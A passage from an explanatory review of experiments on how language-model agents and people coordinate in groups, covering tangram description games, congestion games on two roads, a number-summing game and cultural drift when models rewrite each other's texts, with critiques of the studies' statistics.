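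Some of this shift was inevitable, since agents wrote three quarters of the sentences in the 75% group. But if the six people had kept writing about rabbits, the average for real-world comparisons would have been about 0.20. It was 0.050, so the people had largely switched to geometry too.

The researchers also traced where the lasting words came from. For each word, they counted its uses in the three rounds starting with its first appearance, then divided the agents' uses by the agents' share of the group and the people's uses by theirs. A score of 50% means that agents and people used the word equally often per head. At a 33.3% share, agents scored 60.7%. Chen and colleagues describe this as agents contributing 60.7% of the final words, but the score compares uses per head. For a single word, it would mean that agents made about 44% of the early uses, which is still more than their share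 of the group.

They calculated the same score for clusters of sentences with similar content and divided it by the score for words. This content-to-word ratio was 0.60 when agents made up 33.3% of the group, 1.24 at 50% and 1.27 at 75%, where the agents' content score reached 100%. The researchers conclude that agents influence a group's vocabulary before they influence its ideas.

Like Qwen, GPT-5 tends to describe shapes by their geometry. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 agents take turns describing ten tangrams, while the partner tried to pick the right one from a grid. Human pairs relied on an analogy, such as an ice skater, in 68% of descriptions, compared with 5% for GPT-5 pairs. Each pair played separately, so one group's history can't explain the difference.

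### How a minority of agents can pull a group

Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence partly to a shared prior. In the first round, before anyone had read a partner's sentence, the agents' sentences were already much more alike than the people's. The choice of tangram may have contributed to this. The researchers had the same Qwen model describe each candidate figure ten times and kept the figures whose descriptions had an average similarity between 0.65 and 0.70. The agents' sentences could therefore start out about as similar to each other as the all-human group's were at the end.

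In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of agents that had played a description game together with artificial pairs that had never interacted. The labels overlapped almost completely in both cases, with no statistically detectable difference, so high overlap between two agents is not in itself evidence of a convention. The agents in Jones and colleagues' experiment did learn from playing. GPT-5 pairs picked the right figure 56% of the time in the first ten rounds and 99% of the time by the fourth set of ten.

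In the 24-member game, a person has good reason to aim for a cluster of similar sentences, even if they find the description poor. Suppose two sentences have a similarity of 0.7 if they share a wording and 0.3 if they do not. The table shows the similarity a person could then expect with a random partner among the other 23 members.

| Agents in the group | Writing like the agents | Writing like the other people, once they agree |
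|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 18 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

A wording that nobody else uses earns 0.30. In the early rounds people write many different sentences, so the agents' wording is the best choice available even when there are only eight agents. If people agree on a wording of their own, it becomes a better choice than the agents' wording with three or eight agents, about equally good with twelve, and much worse with eighteen. These similarities are made up, but they illustrate how the agents' head start and the payoffs alone could produce competition at the middle shares and agent-led agreement at 75%.

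The agents' behaviour changed less than people's during the session, so a head start for the agents' wording could last. Between the first and second halves, the similarity between a member's consecutive sentences rose by 0.143 for people and 0.059 for agents. The researchers also report that people adopted more of their partners' wording early on than agents did. However, the formula as printed compares a member's new sentence with the one their partner wrote in the same round, which the member could not yet have read, so it measures movement towards the group in general rather than copying from a particular partner.

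To test the mechanism directly, Chen and colleagues changed the agents while keeping their share at 33.3%:

| Agents | Final similarity | Content-to-word ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, neutral prompt | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| Qwen 32B, prompted to imitate partners | No significant change | 0.342 |
| Qwen 32B, prompted to keep their own wording | 0.483 | 1.304 |
| Qwen 7B, neutral prompt | 0.725 | 0.462 |

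Agreement was weaker with stubborn agents, as the explanation predicts. The researchers take the high ratio in that group as a sign of greater influence on ideas, but the ratio also rises when the agents' word score falls, so a high ratio alone cannot show greater influence.

The smaller model produced the largest change. The group with eight Qwen 7B agents reached the same final similarity as the one with eighteen Qwen 32B agents. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model could not keep its wording consistent from round to round, which left people free to converge among themselves. If so, the number of agents alone does not determine the regime. But this group may instead have happened to find a good sentence early.

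### Reluctance to copy an AI

After the game, each person reviewed nine of their own rounds. For each round, they guessed whether the partner was a person or an AI, or said they were unsure, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. In the groups with 12.5% to 50% agents, people were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. Ratings were 0.46 points lower when people guessed "AI" (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.67) in a regression that controlled for the share of agents, the length of the partner's sentence, and its similarity to the person's own sentence and to the group's average.

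This could be a reluctance to copy machines, but the guesses were not randomly assigned. Someone who finds a sentence stiff and overly geometric may dislike it and conclude that an AI wrote it for the same reason. The regression also treats the 495 ratings as independent, although each of the 55 people gave nine. A better test would show people identical sentences and randomly attribute them to a person or an AI.

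Ratings were higher for sentences closer to the group's average, which Chen and colleagues interpret as pressure to conform. In this game, however, a sentence close to the average also tends to earn more with the next partner, so people who cared only about money would show the same preference.

In the 75% group, the reluctance reversed. People in this group were also less likely than those in the 12.5% group to agree with the final description. This combination is plausible, because people may follow a convention that benefits them while disliking it, but the 75% group included only six people.

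In other experiments, people and language models still had difficulty coordinating when the partner's identity was hidden. When Jones and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to use analogies and shorten its descriptions over time, 59% of its partners took it for a person, up from 12% with the standard prompt, and messages in mixed pairs were about as short as those in human pairs. The mixed pairs still chose the right figure less often than human pairs and reused fewer words. Since most partners believed they were playing with a person, a dislike of AI cannot fully explain these differences.

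In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) studied a communication game played by 15 human pairs, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B agents, and 15 mixed pairs. Players started with nonsense words for coloured shapes and could change the words as they played. The researchers told all participants that their partner was human. Nine of the 15 people with an AI partner believed this, and their belief made no significant difference to how well they communicated.

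The invented languages of the mixed pairs were more like those of human pairs than those of agent pairs. Human pairs kept more distinct words and made them shorter, while agent pairs often reused a word for several meanings. In the half-and-half group of 24, by contrast, people moved further towards the agents. One possible reason is that a model's training data contains plenty of geometric descriptions but provides little basis for choosing one nonsense word over another.

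### One session per condition

Chen and colleagues assigned 127 people at random to eight conditions, consisting of the five agent shares and the three variations at 33.3%. The number of people in each condition shows how many sessions there were:

$$24+21+16+12+6+16+16+16=127$$

Each of these numbers is enough for exactly one group of 24, with agents filling the remaining places. Each condition therefore had one session, and the evidence for the three regimes comes from five sessions.

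The paper nevertheless reports very small p-values. For the drop at 33.3%, it gives $z=-12.3$ and $p<0.001$, without describing the test. With a single group per condition, a test can only produce such a value if it treats members, pairs or sentences as independent. The comparison between the rabbit and the triangles treats sentences as independent, since its reported statistics fit two samples of 120 sentences (24 members times five rounds).

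The naming game shows why treating agents in the same population as independent can mislead. Suppose two identical populations of 24 agents play it, and by chance one settles on Q and the other on M. A test that treats all 48 agents as independent compares 24 out of 24 agents using Q in the first population with none out of 24 in the second, and gives a p-value below one in a trillion. The populations do differ, but their design didn't cause the difference.

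The same problem can be written as an equation. Let $y_{ij}$ be the score of member $i$ in session $j$:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+\beta_j+u_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $\beta_j$ the effect of the share of agents. The term $u_j$ stands for everything else that is particular to the session, such as who signed up and which sentence caught on first, and $e_{ij}$ for differences between members. With one session per condition, $\beta_j$ and $u_j$ always occur together, and no calculation can separate them. If $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $u_j$ and $e_{ij}$, the uncertainty of a session's average is

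$$\sqrt{\sigma_u^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{24}},$$

but a test across members includes only the second term. Recruiting larger groups would shrink that term and leave the first untouched.

The consensus scores have further problems of this kind. A member's score is their average similarity to everyone else, so each pair counts towards two members' scores. The researchers also subtract each member's average over the session and add back the session's average. This adjustment doesn't change the group's result, but it removes lasting differences between members, which tends to narrow the error bars.

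Nobody has repeated a session of the 24-member game, so how much its sessions vary is unknown. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large such variation can be. In the experiment, statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease passed between neighbours on a grid of 25 positions, and each participant chose a statement and rewrote it to reflect what the group would agree with. After eight rounds, in a single run of each network, opinions had a variance of 0.45 in the all-human network and 0.20 in a network with equal numbers of people and Grok-4-Fast agents.

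The all-agent network ran 21 times with the same instructions and ended at an average of 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.49. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 between runs, which is more than the 0.25 gap between the human and half-and-half networks. Networks that include people may vary less, but finding out would take repeated runs, which Gaubert and colleagues say are needed. If their result holds, it also conflicts with the three regimes, because the half-and-half network reached more agreement than either of the others.

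In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of grid for passing on stories. They found that the vocabulary of a network made up half of people and half of GPT-4o fell between that of people and that of GPT-4o. Here too, the all-human condition had exactly enough people (625) for a different person to fill each of the 25 positions in each of the 25 rounds.

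### Evidence from separate pairs

When members play in pairs, each pair is a separate session, so researchers can run dozens of them. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, human pairs improved from 81% to 93% correct over 50 turns, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. GPT-5 pairs were more accurate than human pairs by the end, but their descriptions stayed above 50 words. Pairs of one person and one AI started at 54% and reached only about 70%. People often proposed short names that their AI partners did not adopt.

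Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, also found that mixed pairs struggled. In each of four rounds, one partner described the same twelve baskets in a given order and the other tried to put them in that order. Both could chat freely. The 32 human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. In the 17 pairs where GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. The 22 pairs where a person described them to GPT-5.2 had the lowest accuracy in the first round and did not improve.

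A failure to agree on names explains only part of this. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, which would have confused any partner. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents also got worse, from 92% to 77%, whereas pairs of GPT-5 agents had improved in the tangram game. In the main basket experiment, GPT-5.2 ran without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, agent pairs scored 92% to 100% in the last round, but Zeng and colleagues ran each of these settings at most twice.

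The two experiments make it plausible that a person and an agent find it harder to agree than two people do, which fits the low similarity in the groups of 24 with middle shares of agents. But a mixed pair always has one person and one agent, so experiments with pairs cannot test whether a few agents help a larger group or whether many agents take it over.

### What a replication would need

A replication would have to run several sessions at each share of agents, assign people to sessions at random, and compare sessions rather than members. Suppose there are $n$ sessions in each of two conditions, and every session in one condition ends with more agreement than every session in the other. A two-sided test that reshuffles whole sessions between the conditions then gives

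$$p=\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

With one session per condition, the smallest possible p-value is 1. With three it is 0.1, and with four it is 0.03, so reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least four sessions per condition, even if the results do not overlap. One session at each of the five shares takes 79 people in total, and four at each take 316. If the results overlap, as they probably would, the experiment needs more sessions. It would also need to test shares between 12.5% and 33.3% and between 50% and 75% to locate the boundaries of the regimes.

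All eight sessions used the same tangram. Future sessions should use different figures, because one that looks less like a rabbit, or more like something everyone recognises, might give the people or the agents a different advantage.

They should also use different models. Chen and colleagues argue that their main findings come from training methods common to current models, and expect only the exact boundaries to vary. Their result with the smaller Qwen model suggests that more than the boundaries may vary. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (2025), five models that accept images picked the right tangram only 10% to 30% of the time and barely improved, while people improved from 78% to 96%. Groups that mix models would be a further test, because their agents would have less similar priors. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro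 or Claude Opus 4.5, last-round accuracy ranged from 8% to 63%, with no more than two runs per pairing.

The participants came from universities in China and wrote in English after passing a language screening. People may copy an agent's sentences more readily when writing in a second language, so the experiment should be repeated in the participants' first language.

Consensus also needs an independent measure. MiniLM both scored the sentences for payment and measured the outcome, so members may partly have learned what it rates as similar. Researchers could instead ask outsiders to pick the tangram from the group's final sentences, which would show whether the shared description helps a newcomer. They should also separately report the similarity among people, among agents, and between people and agents, to distinguish a group that fails to agree from one in which people and agents have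 settled on different descriptions.

Finally, some sessions could replace the agents with people who have practised describing the tangram in the same geometric terms. If these groups behaved like the mixed ones, the cause would be that several members started with the same way of describing the tangram, not that those members were language models.

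## Coordination when members should not all do the same

The naming and description games reward members for making the same choice, but on roads, in restaurants and on power grids, members of a group do better when they spread out. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the best-known version of this problem, which Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. A bar in Santa Fe is pleasant only if attendance stays below some limit. Each week, people decide separately whether to go, knowing only past attendance. Any prediction that they all share and act on turns out to be wrong. For example, after a quiet week, more people expect to find room, so more of them go and the bar fills up.

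People usually handle such problems well. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) reviews experiments in which players decide whether to enter a market of limited size. The number who enter settles near capacity, even though individual players remain hard to predict. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), theory suggests that groups succeed at this more because their members use different strategies than because each member is sophisticated. Copies of one language model may be sophisticated, but they tend to use the same strategy.

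### Twenty drivers and two roads

Suppose 20 drivers commute every morning on two identical roads, and a road carrying $n$ of them takes $20+4n$ minutes. With ten drivers on each road, everyone needs 60 minutes, and a driver who switched alone would need 64.

Now suppose that yesterday 12 drivers took road A and 8 took road B. A took 68 minutes and B took 52, so two drivers should move from A to B. But if all 20 drivers follow the rule "take yesterday's faster road", they all take B and need 100 minutes. The next day they all switch to A because it was empty the day before.

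Thinking one step further doesn't help if every driver does it. Drivers who expect the others to rush to B will choose A. All 20 then spend 100 minutes on A. B is again the emptier road, so each driver again expects the others to rush there and stays on A the next day. Under the simpler rule, the drivers switch back and forth between the roads instead.

Identical drivers can avoid both outcomes by leaving the choice to chance. If $p$ is the share of drivers on road A, the average trip takes

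$$T=60+160\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

minutes. When all 20 drivers flip a coin, the variance of $p$ is $1/80$, so the average trip takes $60+160/80=62$ minutes, only two more than a perfect split.

### A tip and a warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had populations of 50 agents play this game. The agents ran on gpt-5.4-mini without step-by-step reasoning. Travel times depended on the share of agents on each road, exactly as in the example. Each agent saw which roads it had taken and its travel times for the last five days, and it was also prompted to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers varied the daily traffic broadcast and ran ten sessions of 60 rounds with each version.

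| Broadcast | Agents choosing yesterday's emptier road | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 min |
| Tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 64 min |
| The same tip plus a warning | 4% | 95 min |

The warning added that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested.

Without a broadcast, the populations swung from one road to the other. In one session, the agents split 29 to 21 in the second round. In the third, everyone on the slower road switched and only two agents left the faster one, which put 48 of the 50 on the same road. With the warning, about 96% of agents stayed on the same road day after day. When 47 agents share a road, each needs 95 minutes, and any of them could cut the trip to 26 minutes by switching alone. The researchers continued all ten of these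 sessions to round 100, and the agents remained crowded on one road in every session.

Swinging and freezing cost about the same because the cost depends only on how far the split is from even. If $f$ is the share of agents choosing yesterday's emptier road, then the average over many rounds is

$$60+160\left[\left(\bar f-\tfrac12\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)\right].$$

Shares of 96% and 4% are equally far from one half, and either adds about 34 minutes.

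Under the warning, 89% of the agents' written reasons in one session mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This fits the cleverer rule in the example, although a written reason does not prove what produced the choice. The prompt also told agents to consider the other drivers, which may have encouraged this reasoning. But populations given the bare tip got the same instruction and stayed near balance, so the instruction alone cannot explain the freeze.

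The warning affected other models in the same way, but less strongly. It reduced the share of agents following the tip from 26% to 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 24% to 13% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It lengthened their trips by only 3 to 5 minutes, and none of their populations met the researchers' criterion for being frozen. Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. With low or medium reasoning, gpt-5.4-mini no longer froze under the warning, and trips took 70 to 75 minutes. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, froze in all ten sessions, including five that gave the tip without the warning. More reasoning can therefore lead agents to avoid the emptier road even without a warning.

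### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also had 240 people play the game for 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times, and six saw the tip with the warning. Their trips averaged 62.0 and 61.8 minutes, respectively, about what coin flips would produce. Trips in GPT populations of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes.

On average, people chose the emptier road 51% of the time with either broadcast, but they did not choose at random. Some nearly always took the recommended road and others nearly always avoided it, and these tendencies carried over strongly from the first half of the session to the second (correlations of 0.73 and 0.81). Among 100 GPT agents that saw the warning, 98 chose the emptier road in fewer than 10% of rounds. People's varied habits could explain why the human groups stayed balanced, but the experiment did not test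 this by, for example, grouping people with similar habits.

The comparison between people and agents is imperfect because the researchers paid people for short trips, while the agents had only an instruction. The instructions for people also did not ask them to think about how others would react. People might spread out less evenly if the instructions pushed all of them to anticipate the others.

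The mixed experiment had 24 rooms of 20 players, of whom 5, 10 or 15 were GPT agents and the rest were people. Across all rooms, 240 people and 240 agents played 40 rounds, always with the tip and the warning. People knew some players were AI-controlled, but not how many. Imbalance in the table is the average distance of a road's share from one half, so 0 is an even split and 0.5 means everyone is on one road.

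| Agents in the room | Imbalance | People choosing the emptier road | People's travel time | Agents' travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 65% | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 0.09 | 83% | 57 min | 67 min |
| 15 | 0.26 | 91% | 44 min | 80 min |

In their preregistered analysis, the researchers grouped the rooms into eight blocks, each with one room of every composition, and compared the 15-agent room with the 5-agent room in each block. Imbalance was higher with 15 agents in all eight blocks, by an average of 0.095 per five additional agents. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all eight going in the predicted direction would be $1/2^8=1/256$, so $p=0.004$.

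This test assumes that the blocks are independent, but some blocks shared recruitment periods. When Ezaki and colleagues treated blocks from the same original period as one unit, $p$ rose to 0.06, and when they grouped all blocks linked by any shared period, it rose to 0.25. Both are the lowest values possible with so few units. They also caution that the platform first filled the rooms that needed 15 people, then those that needed 10, then those that needed 5, so people in different kinds of room may have differed in when they arrived or how long they had waited. The researchers had also already seen early results when they authorised completing the last six rooms.

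Arrival order is unlikely to explain the high imbalance with 15 agents. In 80% of the rounds analysed in these rooms, all 15 agents chose the same road. That road then carries at least three quarters of the drivers, so the imbalance is at least 0.25 whatever the people do. Arrival order matters more for the differences in how people behaved, which could partly reflect who was in which room. But people also changed within a session, which arrival order explains less easily. In rooms with 15 agents, the share of people choosing the emptier road rose from 62% in rounds 2 to 5 to 95% in the last ten rounds.

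The people did not need to understand the agents to do this. When the true shares of AI players were 25%, 50% and 75%, people's average estimates at the end were 63%, 67% and 69%. They switched roads 73% of the time after a slow trip and 22% after a fast one, and this habit alone would lead them to the road the agents avoided. They moved away from the agents because this game rewarded differing, whereas in the 24-member tangram game, which rewarded matching, people had moved towards the agents' wording.

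The people gained without slowing the agents, since any person who joined the agents' road would have added four minutes to each agent's trip. With 15 agents on one road and five people on the other, the formula gives trips of 80 and 40 minutes, close to the observed 80 and 44. The average for the whole room, 71 minutes, does not show that the agents' trips took almost twice as long as the people's. If agents drove on behalf of clients, those clients would have the longer trips.

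### Adding up to a hidden number

In the road game, half the group has to act differently from the other half. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) describes a game called Group Binary Search, in which members have to divide a correction among themselves. Each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round, they all receive the same feedback, either directional ("too high" or "too low") or numerical ("too high by 25"). If ten players hear that the sum is 20 too low and each adds 20, the group overshoots by 180. To reach the target, each could add 2, or one could add 20 while the other nine keep their numbers the same.

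Each session had ten games of up to 15 rounds, and the games alternated between the two kinds of feedback. The researchers ran 18 sessions per condition, with groups of 2 to 17 agents, to match a 2011 human experiment. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the average number of rounds a group needed, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds. In the single-model rows, the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

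| Group | 2–3 players, numerical | 2–3 players, directional | 10–17 players, numerical | 10–17 players, directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.0 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 |
| Mixed models | 13.8 | 8.4 | 15.0 | 14.1 |

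In the smallest groups with directional feedback, every model was faster than people. But people benefited greatly from learning the size of the error, while the models benefited little or did worse. The comparison is least certain for the largest groups, with only four sessions each.

Part of the problem is that the models overreact to feedback. Maini and colleagues fitted a line relating the change in a group's sum to the error the group had just been told about. A slope of −1 would correct the error exactly. The human slopes averaged −0.77 and the models' −1.39. At these averages, a human group that is 20 too low would be about 5 too low in the next round, while a group of agents would be about 8 too high. The largest Gemini groups with step-by-step prompts did far worse than the average suggests. They never solved a game with numerical feedback, and ended 147 away from the target on average.

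The agents also rarely kept the same number from one round to the next, which the researchers call an action bias. Their switching rate often started near 100%, and near the end of a game they still changed their numbers much more often than people did. Some people kept one number for a whole game with numerical feedback, which no agent ever did. The share of such players rose from 4% in the smallest groups to 12% in the medium ones and 19% in the largest. When one player keeps the same number, the others have one fewer player's changes to allow for. People also got faster from game to game, by 0.9 rounds with directional feedback and 0.6 with numerical feedback, whereas most models hardly improved.

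Agents that ran on the same model sometimes submitted identical numbers. Two agents that always did so could never reach an odd target, because the sum of two identical whole numbers is even.

Mixing models should remove this obstacle, so Maini and colleagues also tested groups that combined Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. Behaviour became more varied, but performance did not improve. It was worse in games with numerical feedback, where mixed groups of two or three solved 14%, compared with 41% to 100% for single-model groups, and larger mixed groups solved none. Different agents can still all overreact, and they may find each other's changes harder to anticipate.

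### Would randomness or a mix of models help?

An earlier experiment supports the idea that a little randomness can help a group coordinate. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people for a colouring game on 230 networks of 20 positions each. Each player chose one of three colours and saw only their neighbours' colours (described in the Chinese commentary *局部随机行为机器人可促进人类整体协作*, 2017). The group won if, within five minutes, no two neighbours had the same colour. In some networks, bots held three of the positions; these were simple programs, not language models.

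Such a group can get stuck when most players have no reason to change colour. A player whose three neighbours show three different colours has a conflict whatever they choose, but the neighbours may be content. A random change nearby can free up a colour. Shirado and Christakis found that slightly random bots, placed at central positions, shortened the median solution time by 55.6%. The bots helped most on hard problems and also changed how the people played with each other. In a commentary, the economist Simon Gächter suggested testing which positions and how much randomness work in other networks. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) extended the work to groups of artificial agents.

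On the two roads, choosing at random would solve nearly the whole problem, since 50 agents flipping coins would need 60.8 minutes instead of 95. But it is difficult to get a model to choose at random. The obvious approach is to raise the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among possible continuations, but this flattens the model's preferences without reversing them. If a model picks one road 96% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, the odds are 24 to 1. At a temperature of 1.0 they become $24^{0.7}\approx 9$ to 1, and the model still picks that road 90% of the time. When Ezaki and colleagues made this change, all five populations that saw the warning still froze.

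Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied the same difficulty in a simpler task. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a colour or another item, and in one condition rewarded them for giving a different answer from another player. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. The models could produce other answers, and when the researchers had them list up to 100 valid ones and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Telling models to randomise therefore helps, though ordinary code that draws a random number would be more reliable.

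In the number game, choosing which number to submit at random would be useless, because only an exact sum wins, but randomly deciding whether to change one's number could help. If ten players would each correct the whole error, but each repeats its previous number with a probability of 0.9, an average of one player changes its number per round. Maini and colleagues trained a Qwen model with rewards for repeating its previous number, which raised its probability of doing so from near 0 to near 100%. Versions with probabilities in between often solved the most games. Giving the agents different temperatures brought no clear benefit. Neither did a prompt that told each agent to develop a unique role and to react less if the others reacted too much, perhaps because every agent received the same advice.

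Ezaki and colleagues did not test a mix of models, so whether one would prevent the freeze on the roads is unknown. In their tests of single models, 4% of GPT agents, 13% of Claude agents and 13% of Gemini agents chose the emptier road under the warning. If each model chose it at the same rate in an equal mix, 10% of all agents would choose it, and trips would take at least $60+160\times0.4^2\approx 86$ minutes. Diversity helps only if the models favor different choices, and all three mostly avoided the emptier road.

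Giving copies of one model different information worked better. In populations of 20 GPT agents, trips took 71 minutes when all the agents saw yesterday's travel times and 95 when all saw the tip with the warning. When 5 saw the warning and 15 saw the travel times, trips took 65 minutes, because the few who avoided the emptier road offset the many who were drawn to it. With 15 warned agents, trips took 80 minutes, so an operator would have to know both tendencies to find the right proportion.

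Showing agents less of each other's past choices may also help. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small model, qwen2.5:7b, played a version of the El Farol game. The group tended to do worse as the researchers let agents see more of these choices, although the decline was not steady and other models may respond differently.

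Remedies that make agents differ can also make it harder for them to agree when they need to. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded identical answers, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two different models 53%, compared with 31% for two people. When they rewarded different answers, pairing different models instead of two copies cut agreement from 27% to 9%.

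## Cultural drift when models pass content to each other

In the games so far, members earned payoffs for matching each other or for spreading out. When agents pass on a story, there is often no payoff, and each agent rewrites what it received. The story still changes a little with every copy. This gradual, unintended change in transmitted content is called cultural drift. It can be random, with each copy erring in an unpredictable direction, or it can be attraction, in which content from different starting points moves towards the same state, called the attractor.

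### Random drift and attraction

Let $x_t$ be some property of a text after $t$ rewrites, such as how positive it sounds. A simple model of its change is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+k\,(x^*-x_t)+\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $x^*$ is the attractor, $k$ is the share of the remaining distance that each rewrite covers, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random error with an average of zero. If $k=0$, only the errors remain. The average of many chains stays where it started, while the chains spread further and further apart. If $k$ lies between 0 and 1, the average after $t$ rewrites is

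$$x^*-(1-k)^t\,(x^*-x_0),$$

and the spread eventually stops growing. The table compares the two cases for texts that start at 0, with an attractor at 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Rewrites | Average, $k=0$ | Spread, $k=0$ | Average, $k=0.1$ | Spread, $k=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

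With $k=0.1$, texts have covered 65% of the distance after ten rewrites. The first step is the largest on average, but even it is only half the size of a typical error, so someone who compared one original with one rewrite would probably see only noise. In the naming game, a slight bias in individual choices similarly produced the collective bias.

A single chain cannot show whether attraction or random drift is at work, because random errors can also move a text from 0 to 1. Researchers need many chains with different starting points, which will converge under attraction but not under random drift.

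### Fifty rewrites of the same text

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with a transmission chain, a design that psychologists have used with people since 1932. Each agent received only an instruction and the previous agent's text, then passed what it wrote to the next agent. Every agent in a chain got the same instruction, which was either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it.

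Each chain started from one of 20 human-written texts (scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments) and ran for 50 rewrites. The main experiment used six models from 2023 and 2024 and three instructions. Each combination of text, model and instruction was repeated five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

One of the original texts was an angry comment ending a friendship with someone who had accused the writer of lying and sneered at their combat experience in Vietnam. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, it was a calmer note that still ended the friendship and mentioned Vietnam. After 50 rounds of writing a new text inspired by the previous one, it had become an essay about empathy and genuine connections. After 50 continuations, it was a tribute to a dead friend.

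The researchers measured such changes by scoring every text on four properties. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity is a score from −1 to 1 based on ratings of individual words. Difficulty is the Gunning fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of difficult words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Length is the number of characters.

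For each combination of model, instruction and property, they then fitted a line that predicts a chain's final value from the value of its original text:

$$x_{50}=I+s\,x_0.$$

A slope $s$ of 1 means that differences between the original texts survive in full, and a slope of 0 means that they have vanished. If another 50 rewrites changed the texts in the same way, and then another 50, the value would approach

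$$x^*=\frac{I}{1-s},$$

provided that $s$ lies between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position and $1-s$ its strength. In the simple model above, $s=(1-k)^{50}$. A pull of 1% per rewrite therefore gives a strength of 0.39, a pull of 5% gives 0.92, and one of 10% gives 0.99. The strength is the share of the distance that a whole chain covers, so it barely distinguishes a moderate pull from a powerful one.

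Attraction was strongest when agents continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was 0.22 to 0.42 (95% credible interval). Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the properties and quickly fell to nearly zero, whereas positivity hardly changed when agents rephrased texts. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral.

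Continuing a text allows more freedom than rephrasing it, but it also removes the original words after one step, because the next agent sees only the continuation. To isolate the effect of freedom, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B one instruction and varied only how much it could change the text, from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom again produced stronger attraction, except for length.

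Tests of single replies would not have shown much of this drift. Texts kept their difficulty after one rewrite but not after many. Under the inspiration instruction, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's, but after nine rewrites Llama's were much less toxic. A developer who compared only first replies might choose the wrong model for a system in which models rewrite each other's output.

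Instruction tuning affects where the texts end up. In tests of Mixtral and Llama-3-70B, the instruction-tuned versions drew texts towards shorter and more difficult writing than the base versions did, and pulled them more strongly towards low toxicity.

All 72 combinations had a slope between −1 and 1, so they all have an attractor by the researchers' definition. The slopes are weaker evidence than they seem, because toxicity and positivity have upper and lower limits. A text that starts at the upper limit can only move down, and even random drift would eventually erase its starting value. But the toxicity values gathered in a narrow peak, which random drift would not normally produce.

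A straight line also allows only one attractor. In the chains of both Llama models, positivity ended up clustered around two values, so the estimated attractor can lie between the clusters, where few texts end.

### A language over eight generations

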